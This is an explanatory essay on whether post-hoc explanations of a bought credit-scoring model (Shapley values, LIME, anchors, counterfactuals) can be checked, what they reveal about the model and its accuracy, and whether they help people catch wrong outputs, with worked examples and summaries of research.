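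Much of this disagreement probably arises because the methods answer different questions. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares the applicant with other people. Both can be right, which doesn't help a user who has to pick one. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who had encountered disagreements at work how they resolved them. Seven had personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method; five had no clear answer; and only two proposed a measure such as faithfulness. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations of the same prediction, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better. A lender that chooses this way will tend to discard explanations that could have revealed an unexpected problem.

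Both studies are now several years old, and neither tested a large language model. They remain relevant to credit scores because LIME and Shapley values still work the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement between explanation methods when they train a model. Only the vendor could do this for a purchased score, and agreement produced by such training would be weaker evidence than agreement that arose without it.

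### When the inputs are linked

Choices remain even if the vendor and the lender agree on Shapley values. Suppose that missed payments and high debt always occur together. Half of the applicants have both problems and score 70, and half have neither and score 10, so the average is 40. As in the earlier example of the house moves, the attributions depend on how the software fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. There are at least three ways to do this:

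| How the software fills in unknown inputs | Average score | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real applicants who share the known inputs | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| From any real applicant, ignoring the known inputs | 40 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Each input separately, as if they were unrelated | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 |

In the top row, the missed payment implies the high debt. The expected score therefore rises from 40 to 70 once the software has either fact, and adding the other doesn't change it. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 30-point increase, or 15 points.

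The middle row follows the "interventional" definition that Günther and colleagues give. The software holds the missed payment fixed and copies the debt from a random applicant. Half the time, this creates a nonexistent applicant with a missed payment and low debt, who would score 30. The expected score is 50 with only the missed payment fixed and 45 with only the debt fixed. The missed payment adds 10 points if it is fixed first and 25 if it is fixed second, an average of 17.5. The debt adds 5 or 20, an average of 12.5.

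The method in the bottom row breaks the link even when calculating the starting average, so it gives the same attributions as the original example. It also uses people who do not exist, and it measures the applicant's score from an average other than the lender's real one.

All three pairs of numbers follow correctly from their definitions. But if the vendor replaced its formula with f = 10 + 60M, which ignores debt, every real applicant would still get the same score. The top row uses only real applicants, so it would still show 15 and 15 and couldn't be used to distinguish the two formulas. The other two rows would show 30 for the missed payment and 0 for debt.

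The comparison group matters just as much, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. In the original data, where the two problems are unrelated, the vendor might compare the refused applicant only with other people who have high debt, a natural choice for a debt-consolidation loan. Their average score is 45, which leaves 25 points to explain, and the explanation attributes all 25 to her missed payment. If the vendor instead compares her with other people who have missed a payment, their average is 50, and the explanation attributes the whole 20-point difference to her debt.

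### Tests of commercial tools

Many lenders would leave such choices to a commercial tool. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research centre, to evaluate such tools for consumer lending. FinRegLab lists the suppliers as Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI, and the team also tested several open-source tools. The team built a range of credit models and examined the tools' fidelity (faithfulness), consistency and usability. For consistency, it checked whether different tools gave similar information when they answered the same question about the same model, which is more useful to a buyer than comparing methods that answer different questions.

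FinRegLab's *Explainability and fairness in machine learning for credit underwriting* cautiously concludes that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent and responsible use. A shorter paper from the project, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports a clearer success at a different task, finding that automated searches for less discriminatory models can improve measures of fairness. This is good evidence that such tools can help build fairer models, but not that their explanations are accurate.

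The researchers had an advantage over the lender because they built the models they tested. The lender could partly copy this approach by writing a small formula, like the one for missed payments and debt, and asking the supplier to run its explanation tool on that formula. If the tool gave weight to a change of address, which the formula ignores, the supplier would need to give a good reason, such as that the tool is defined to spread credit among linked inputs. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a tool that handles three inputs well may still do badly on three hundred.

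### When the provider has an interest in the answer

The choices described so far could all be made honestly. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider what changes when the party giving the explanation has an interest in its content. Their main example is a bank that refuses a loan and must explain why. The applicant might use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank's best choice is an explanation that nobody can contest.

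An interested party's account can still be useful if others can check it against the facts, as they can with a witness in court. Bordt and colleagues argue that an explanation of a complicated model cannot be checked this way, because the model has no single true reason for an output. An absurd method, such as one that ignores the model, can be ruled out, but many reasonable ones remain. The bank can pick the one that suits it without lying, and the applicant cannot show that another would have been more correct. She therefore has no grounds to treat the explanation as neutral evidence.

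Experiments on the German loan data produced more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant, which suggests that there is plenty of room for choice. The choice of model also matters. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their Shapley explanations could differ even for a patient on whom the models agreed. Providers can also deliberately make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

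The argument is strongest for open questions such as "Why did the model refuse her?" A narrower question can have a single right answer. For example, anyone who reruns the model with the applicant's debt set to low and everything else unchanged will get a score of 30. Most of the ambiguity arises when somebody condenses many such answers into two or three numbers, or decides which of several true answers to report. A buyer can therefore leave the vendor less discretion by asking for specific results instead of a general explanation.

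It is less clear how far the argument applies between a vendor and its buyer. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer of a system and its user as one party, because their interests usually align. The lender and its vendor both want accurate scores, and the vendor wants the lender to renew the contract. But their interests differ while the vendor is trying to make the sale, and if bad scores lead to a claim for compensation. A long relationship may help, because, as Bordt and colleagues point out, a provider has more reason to be truthful if it expects to keep dealing with the same people, but only if those people can test what it tells them.

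The lender also has a conflict of interest, because it is accountable to the applicant. If it forwards the vendor's explanation, what she receives depends on choices made by both companies, and she probably can't check those choices.

### What the lender needs for a check

To check the vendor's explanation, the lender needs the name and version of the method, its settings, the comparison group, the number of samples, and any random seed (the number used to reproduce the same random draws). It also needs query access to the version of the model that produced the score. It can then repeat the calculation, which for the refused applicant takes four queries, one for each combination of missed payment and debt. If the results match, the vendor ran the method as described, though another method might have been better.

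Once the lender has query access, it may not need the vendor's explanation. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner in this position to ignore the explanations and test the model directly with her own tests. This is good advice for questions such as whether a score disadvantages women, which require many cases anyway. A case handler with one file can still use the explanation as a hint about which query to send first.

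Even a correct explanation may reveal little about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues compare the set of all models that could have given the applicant her score with the subset that would also have given her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the subset is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random noise. By this standard, Shapley values are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but they are if the tree is known to be shallow. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change.

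This is a demanding standard. The applicant still learns correctly from her counterfactual that low debt would have got her the loan, even if the possible models remain as complex as before. But the result is a practical reason for the lender to ask for more than the explanation. The vendor could disclose a limit on the model's complexity, or state a range of similar applicants for whom the explanation also holds, though the lender would need some way to check those claims.

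### Auditing from past cases

Suppose the lender cannot send queries and has only past applications, each with a decision and an explanation from the vendor. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many such cases an auditor needs. In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions inside it. An anchor fits this description well, and for the refused applicant its rule is "refuse".

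The auditor tests each explanation on other cases that happen to fall inside its region, and counts how often the rule gives the wrong decision. She then estimates what share of all explanations have an error rate above some tolerated level γ. If λ is the share of the population that the smallest region covers, the number of cases that is enough grows, apart from constants and logarithms, as

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

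ε₁ is the leeway she allows around γ, and ε₂ is the leeway in the final share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also proved that no auditor can do much better in general, because the number of cases needed must grow at nearly the rate of 1/λ. These results show how that number grows, but they do not give a usable figure for a particular lender.

Explanations are hard to test when they cover tiny regions. The refused applicant's anchor covers 25% of applicants, so 100 random cases would include about 25 that test it. But an explanation might hold only for people who are in the same half of the population as the applicant on each of twenty unrelated inputs. Its region would cover about one person in a million, and even a large lender might never see a second case inside it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an artificial example with twenty inputs where, for some cases, a straight-line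 explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers less than about one case in a billion.

These results assume an auditor who has to take whatever cases arrive, so they are less discouraging for a lender that has query access. The lender can create records inside the region and submit them, so a small region takes no more queries to test than a large one. However, some of the created records may not resemble real applicants. The framework does not cover Shapley values, because they do not come with a region or a rule for the auditor to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that an explanation that passes the audit could still mislead in some other way. They think the way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model.

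### Proof that the vendor ran the agreed method

A lender can use cryptography to check the vendor's calculation without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for LIME. The vendor first computes a short string, called a commitment, from the model's weights and gives it to the lender. The string does not reveal the weights, but the vendor cannot later find different weights that match it. The vendor can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or publish them.

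For each application, the vendor then returns a prediction, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the lender that the calculation is correct without revealing its private numbers. The proof covers the altered copies of the record, the model's output for each copy, the distance-based weights and the fit of the final linear model. The vendor and the lender each contribute a random number to the sampling, so the vendor cannot keep drawing samples until it likes the result. To save time, the proof shows only that the reported linear model is close enough to the best one, without repeating the search for it.

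In tests on three tabular datasets with 14 to 23 inputs, the vendor needed at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof for a neural network with standard LIME, and the recipient could check it in about 0.12 seconds. But the networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units each, the forests had five or six trees, and each explanation used 300 altered copies, far fewer than the thousands LIME's inventors used. The proofs also required rounded weights, which reduced the networks' accuracy by about 1%. The results show that the idea works on small models, but not that it would be practical for a vendor with a large one.

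The commitment might be more useful to the lender than the explanation. If the vendor updates the model between March and April, its new proofs will not match the old commitment, and the lender will find out. The lender can also be sure that the vendor used the same model for the score and the explanation.

A valid proof does not show whether the vendor's earlier choices were sound. If the vendor alone picked the width of LIME's neighbourhood, the proof confirms only that the vendor used that width, so the lender should agree the settings before the vendor commits to them. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their system cannot detect a model corrupted before the commitment, and that explanations must separately be faithful, stable and robust to attack. The calculation never uses the loans' outcomes, so a valid proof is not evidence that the score is accurate.

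## Does an accurate explanation show that the output is right?

The refused applicant's attributions were 21.25 points for her missed payment and 16.25 for her high debt. Added to the average score of 32.5, they give her score of 70. Suppose the lender looks up 100 past borrowers who had both problems, were otherwise much like her, and got their loans before the lender began buying the score. If 20 of them defaulted, the score is 50 points too high for people like her. That gap is too large to be luck, since about 95% of samples of 100 from a group with a 70% default rate would contain between 61 and 79 defaults. At a risk of 20%, she is well under the refusal line of 35, so the lender has turned away a customer it would have wanted.

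The explanation is still faithful. Calculating her Shapley values doesn't involve y, the variable for whether a borrower defaulted, so the two values would be the same if 70 of the 100 borrowers had defaulted. The method makes the attributions add up to the model's output, whatever it is, which is why they add up to 70 here. LIME, anchors, counterfactuals and partial dependence don't use outcomes either. Of the methods described so far for scores, only the outcome version of permutation importance and the comparison of a mimic with an outcome model do.

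### Sensible reasons and odd ones

A case handler who reads the explanation might think that missed payments and high debts are good reasons to expect a default, that the model relied on them, and that its score is therefore probably right. This argument also assumes that the applicant's record is correct, but the missed payment could be a bank's mistake. It assumes that the two facts predict default among this lender's customers, who may differ from the vendor's. It also assumes that the model gives the facts the right weight, which is easy to overlook because the reasons can look the same when the weight is wrong. Suppose a rival vendor's formula gave everybody two-sevenths of the first vendor's score. The applicant would score 20, the correct figure, and her missed payment would still account for 57% of the gap between her score and the average, and her debt for 43%. A case handler who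 saw only these percentages would see the same reasons for the correct score as for the first vendor's, which is 50 points too high.

Sensible reasons are some evidence of a sound model, but usually not much, because most bad models probably have sensible reasons too. A vendor is unlikely to sell a credit score that depends on the first letter of a surname, but it could easily sell one that relies on debts and missed payments and was built on data that is ten years old or comes from a different kind of borrower. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the scores a lender might buy are accurate enough for its customers, and that 95% of the accurate scores and 85% of the inaccurate ones give sensible-looking reasons. Sensible reasons then raise the probability that a score is accurate from 80% to 82%, and odd reasons lower it to 57%.

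So an odd reason is more informative on these numbers, though the score is still more likely to be accurate than not. Some odd reasons do reveal faults. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the scanner type. Scanner type might predict fractures in one hospital, for instance if staff use a portable scanner for patients who can't walk. The model could then be accurate there but fail at another hospital that buys it.

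Other odd reasons are real patterns the reader didn't know about. Suppose explanations of a lender's scores show that a recent change of address lowers the predicted risk. The vendor's software may have recorded missing addresses as recent moves, or recent movers may be safer because many of them have just passed a landlord's checks. More explanations won't show which is true. The lender has to compare the default rates of borrowers with similar debts and payment records who did and didn't move recently. The explanation was useful because it gave the lender a specific comparison to make.

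### What an explanation rules out

Even if an explanation is not evidence about defaults, it should be evidence about the model. Günther and colleagues set out to define when it is, in a paper first titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Their test, mentioned earlier, depends on which possible models the explanation rules out.

The lender's example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the lender knows that the vendor's model uses only missed payments and debt and returns scores from 0 to 100. The model is then a table of four scores. The applicant's own score fixes one of them at 70 and leaves three unknown. Her attributions narrow the possibilities, because most tables would not give her 21.25 and 16.25. Here are three tables that would, starting with the vendor's real one:

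| Neither problem | Missed payment only | High debt only | Both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| 0 | 35 | 25 | 70 |

In every remaining table, if somebody with only high debt scores c, then somebody with only a missed payment scores c + 10 and somebody with neither problem scores 50 − 2c. The explanation has usefully reduced three unknown scores to one. But the lender still can't rule out a model that refuses people with neither problem (middle row) or one that refuses people for a missed payment alone (bottom row).

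Günther and colleagues write F_predict for the set of possible models that fit the applicant's score, and F_explain for the set that also fit her explanation. They call an explanation trivial if the two sets are the same. An "explanation" that just repeats the score is trivial because, although it is perfectly faithful, it rules out no further models. A plausible story that somebody invents without looking at the model is also trivial.

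Ruling out a few models is not enough, however. Take decision trees with at most three levels of questions, whose output is flat except where it jumps. The gradient at the applicant's record is almost certainly zero, and this excludes only the trees that have a jump at exactly her values. To tell such cases from useful ones, Günther and colleagues compare the sizes of F_predict and F_explain by a standard measure, Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can imitate pure noise. Pick n records at random and flip a coin for each, writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the model g in the set whose outputs follow the coins most closely, and average over many repetitions:

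R = average of the largest value, over every g in the set, of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)

If outputs run from −1 to 1, a set that includes a model for every possible pattern of coin flips has an R of 1. A set with a single model has an R of 0, because one fixed pattern matches random flips no better than chance. An explanation is informative if R is lower for F_explain than for F_predict. If R stays the same, the remaining models can match random outputs for other applicants as well as before.

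### Where the information runs out

By this standard, whether an explanation is informative depends on how much the buyer already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient has a limited size and cannot change quickly |
| Shapley values (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
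| Anchor with some exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual (some record with a different decision) | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a limited depth, or the output cannot change quickly and the buyer sees the new score |

The proofs mostly work by altering a model where the change would go unnoticed. For gradients, one can bend any smooth model in a tiny area around the applicant's record until it has the required gradient there. Nobody else's score changes, so the gradient is no guide to anybody else's score. This works even for models that stay extremely close to a straight line, as long as they are allowed small, steep ripples. For the gradient at one record to be a guide to nearby records, there must be a limit on how fast the steepness changes, not just on the steepness itself.

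An applicant's Shapley values take the whole population into account, but they depend only on the overall average score and the scores of records that share at least one exact value with hers. If the inputs are amounts such as income to the penny, almost no other real applicant will share a value with her. A deep enough tree can then give any list of other applicants almost any scores without changing her attributions. This holds even for models that add up a separate effect for each input, which are the kind that suits Shapley values best.

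Anchors are uninformative in these theorems because they allow exceptions. If a rule has a precision of 0.95, 5% of the cases it covers can get a different decision, and in a deep tree these could be any of the covered cases. Most readers would still call the rule informative, since a random applicant who meets its conditions has a 95% chance of getting the same decision. This chance doesn't count under the definition, because the best-fitting model is chosen after the records are drawn. The definition is therefore stricter than the everyday meaning of "informative", and an explanation that is "uninformative" in these theorems may still be useful for some purposes.

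Two kinds of explanation remain informative for trees of any depth because they cover a whole region. An anchor with no exceptions guarantees the same decision for everybody who meets its conditions. If a counterfactual is truly the nearest record with a different decision, everybody closer to the applicant gets the same decision as she does. In practice, software usually finds a nearby record by a quick search, without proving that it is the nearest, so it doesn't provide this guarantee. A vendor could also guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within some distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that such a guarantee makes gradients informative for any model whose steepness is limited.

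A lender may find it hard to get a useful promise that a vendor's model is simple. For Shapley values and trees with at most K levels, the proof uses at least 2^K records, which is 64 for six levels. But many credit models add up hundreds of trees, and a sum of 100 six-level trees can be as complicated as one tree with 600 levels, for which 2^K has 181 digits. A vendor's truthful promise that its trees are shallow may therefore make its explanations informative only in a technical sense. The theory can't show how informative they are, because it tests only whether R falls, not by how much.

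Günther and colleagues conclude that the buyer can deduce nothing tangible from current local explanations unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They find it hard to imagine such explanations being suitable for audits, regulation or high-risk uses. This seems right for a lender that receives one explanation and knows nothing else. It matters less for a lender with query access, which can submit other applicants' records and see the model's outputs for them.

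None of this theory, including its positive results, involves outcomes. If a model is linear, one score and its gradient determine the whole formula, and no explanation could be more informative. The lender could then calculate any applicant's score, but it still would not know that only 20 in 100 of its customers who score 70 default.

### What attributions can test

A case handler usually wants to know something specific, such as whether a slightly higher income would reduce this applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions from methods with two properties can answer such questions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's attribution must depend only on its own effect.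 Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

If income is a model's only input, the Shapley value of income is the applicant's score minus the average score. If her score is average, income gets an attribution of zero, even if an extra £1,000 would change her score sharply. If her score is above average, the attribution is positive, whether a rise in income would increase the score or reduce it. The attribution compares her score with the population average, but the case handler wants to know how small changes to her record would affect her score.

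Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose somebody uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls as an input increases. Sensitivity is the rate at which the person is sure to detect one of these behaviours, and specificity is the rate at which they are sure to recognise the other, in both cases for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

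specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who guarantees to detect 80% of rising scores cannot guarantee to detect more than 20% of falling ones, and random guessing could do as well. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to an input at all.

The theorem requires a model flexible enough to behave differently away from the applicant's record, as most neural networks are, and inputs that take more than a few values. It doesn't apply to the four-score tables above, where removing the missed payment lowers this applicant's score in every row. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked the average case. In a very simple family of one-input curves, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

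They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. In each sampled case, they varied each input in turn by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted these changes about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The networks for the wine and chess data were right on about 100% and 99% of test cases, so a network's accuracy does not seem to make attributions dependable for these questions. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data, but not on images. A user cannot know in advance where they will work.

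For a buyer, the most useful part of the paper may be the alternative, which is to query the model directly. Suppose an output can change by at most L for each unit of change in an input, and the lender wants to detect a response of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ of the applicant's value. With n queries at random values in that range, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the response 92% of the time, and the test never reports a response that isn't there. The number of queries needed rises quickly if the lender wants to vary many inputs together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries give an over 90% chance of detecting the response.

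*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes crediting groups instead. In the earlier example, where missed payments and high debt always occurred together, different methods split 30 points between the two facts differently. A grouped attribution could report 30 points for the pair without dividing them.

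Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect the inputs that matter locally, even when the calculations are exact and the inputs are unrelated. To illustrate this for Shapley values, suppose a model's formula is 10 + 50MD, so that a missed payment matters only for people with high debt. An applicant with a missed payment and low debt scores 10, and would score 10 without the missed payment. Her Shapley value for the missed payment is still 6.25 points, because it includes comparisons in which she has somebody else's high debt. Amoukou and Brunel propose dividing the population into regions where the same inputs matter and measuring importance within each region. In this example, their method would ideally separate people with low debt from the rest and give the missed payment no credit in the low-debt region. They report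 that the method is more faithful and avoids instability. Like the anchors without exceptions, it explains a region instead of a single record.

### Can explanations expose a misleading cue?

A model can score well in tests by relying on a cue that has no real connection with the outcome, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. When the cue disappears or changes its meaning, the model fails. Explanations ought to be good at finding this fault, since they are meant to show what the model relies on. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used the method to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the background. But this is easier to show if the person already has the cue in mind, and a buyer usually doesn't know which cue to suspect.

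Adebayo and colleagues tested this harder case by building models with known faults. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, every hand X-ray from a child before puberty got the tag, so a network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, regardless of the cue or class.

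They then compared explanations of the faulty and normal networks. For attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered, they measured similarity on a scale where random images score well below 0.1 and anything over 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag, using plain gradients:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
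| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and normal networks on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

In the top row, the maps highlight the tag when somebody suspects it and looks at images that contain it, which is fairly encouraging. But the middle row shows that the maps also highlight the tag for networks that don't use it. For the dog photographs, a normal network's map looked slightly more like that of a faulty network than the faulty network's own map did. A person who relied on these maps would raise many false alarms.

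The bottom row represents somebody who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. Their figures support this less clearly than their text suggests, because a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 is weak by their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. The conclusion may still be right, because two networks' maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the tag, and a buyer has no normal version of the model to compare it with. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no obvious shape to highlight, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

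They also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when somebody thought to test for them, and it missed the blur. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It pointed to images with the cue, but only if the user examined a case that contained the cue.

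In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people not warned about possible cues, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations therefore made people less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only the group that used concept activation rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

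These experiments used image networks, and all the methods need the network's internals or its training data, which a buyer with only query access doesn't have. The experiments did not test LIME or Kernel SHAP. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, in which an attribution method's success depended on the task and the cue. The results are not direct evidence about a credit score, but a lender faces the same problem of not knowing what to look for. Suppose a vendor's score wrongly treats applications through one broker as risky. If none of the files the lender reads came through that broker, the explanations for those files may not reveal the fault.

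However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some types of explanation may be effective, based on a proposed measure that compares every type on one scale when the user doesn't know the cue. If so, explanations may contain traces of a hidden cue that a person looking at a few maps would miss. Those traces would help a vendor or researcher who can compare many models, but a lender with a single bought model may not be able to use them.

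Two of the successes described in earlier sections suggest measuring effects directly instead of relying on somebody to notice a strange reason in an explanation. One compared Lending Club's ratings with loan results, and the other was an automated test with matched loan applications.

### From a correct score to a claim about the world

Suppose the lender has checked the score against outcomes and found that 70 in 100 applicants with both problems do default, as the model predicts. It also has a faithful explanation of how the model gets to 70. It might conclude that high debt makes people default, and offer to help applicants pay their debts down. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. They write about scientists who train a model on data from, say, neuroscience or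 medicine and then explain the model to learn about the brain or the disease, but the lender's reasoning has the same form.

They argue that a reliability check compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model, but neither examines how the world works. A claim about causes or mechanisms needs evidence that the model gets its answers in the same way as the world produces the outcomes, because a model can predict well from correlations alone. Even perfect versions of both checks would not provide that evidence.

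A faithful explanation of the lender's model does not by itself show whether debt causes defaults. High debt might cause them because people with large repayments run out of money. Or unstable work might cause both the high debt and the defaults, while the debt itself does no harm. The default rate for every combination of missed payments and debt could be identical in both cases, so the same model would be equally accurate and have the same faithful explanation. But paying down debts would prevent defaults only in the first case.

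A more detailed explanation would not show whether the output is right either. Oh and Jin point out that even a full account of a network's internal circuits is only a better description of the network. They also identify a problem with checking explanations against expert knowledge. If a credit officer judges an explanation by whether it matches her understanding of why people default, she assumes that the model tracks the real causes. When the explanation doesn't match, she can't tell whether it is unfaithful to the model or the model is wrong about borrowers.

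A lender doesn't need to know why borrowers default if it only wants to refuse loans that would lose money and its score is accurate. Oh and Jin accept that a good record is enough to justify believing a prediction. Their argument matters when the lender also uses the explanation to advise a customer, design a repayment programme or guess whether the score will stay accurate in a recession. In a recession, a correlation between debt and unstable work might break down while a causal effect of debt persisted.

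The central point is close to the familiar warning that correlation is not causation. It is still useful because vendors and researchers work hard to make explanations more faithful, and it is easy to assume that this brings users closer to the causes. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation of a reliable model can suggest a possible cause worth investigating, as long as the suggestion also fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood cases or can be tested. For such a test, the lender could offer help with debts to a random half of its eligible borrowers and compare the two halves' default rates a year later.

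## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

An explanation that can't prove an output right might still be useful if it makes a person check a wrong one more carefully. Researchers have tested this by giving people advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and letting them make the final decision.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Reliance is different from trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong and counting how many of the wrong ones people accepted.

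In this invented example, a case handler reviews 100 pieces of advice from the lender's language model, each ending in "approve" or "refer". When she rejects a piece of advice, she takes the other option. Senior underwriters later decide that 80 pieces of advice were right under the lender's policy and 20 were wrong.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Times she agrees with the AI | Right decisions |
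|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70 | 16 | 86 | 74 |
| Useful explanation | 70 | 6 | 76 | 84 |

The persuasive explanation makes her agree with the AI more often, and she would probably say that she trusts it more, but she doesn't make more right decisions. If accepting wrong advice costs the lender ten times as much as rejecting right advice, the total cost rises from 116 units to 170. The useful explanation barely changes how often she agrees. A vendor that reports only higher agreement or trust therefore hasn't shown that its explanations help.

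If she accepted everything without reading it, she would be right 80 times, which is better than the result in either of the first two rows. So when an AI system is more accurate than the people who use it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will tend to improve their results, even if they catch fewer mistakes. Many experiments on explanations have this problem.

### Seeing the model's formula

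The most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself, if it is simple enough to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers to test whether seeing the model helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but everybody saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

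People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-feature model. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and took no account of the missing bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see this formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation by a rough conversion from the reported statistics. It was about a third in the second experiment, which repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth. For a real apartment with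 one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made worse estimates than people who saw only the predictions, and people who had no model did better than both groups.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. Their later experiments support this. Participants who estimated every price before seeing the model, and then saw the formula, corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw the formula in the first two experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

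A lender could use both ideas without access to the vendor's model. It could ask case handlers to record their own view before they see the advice, and its own software could flag unusual records, such as a large income from a job that began last week.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations seemed to improve decisions, and found that the AI was more accurate than its users in all of them. In one study, people working alone classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51% accuracy, the AI reached 87%, and people with the AI's help reached 75%. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to agree with the AI, and letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate.

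They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. All participants who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

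For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, better than either alone, and people who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on this task or the other two. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table.

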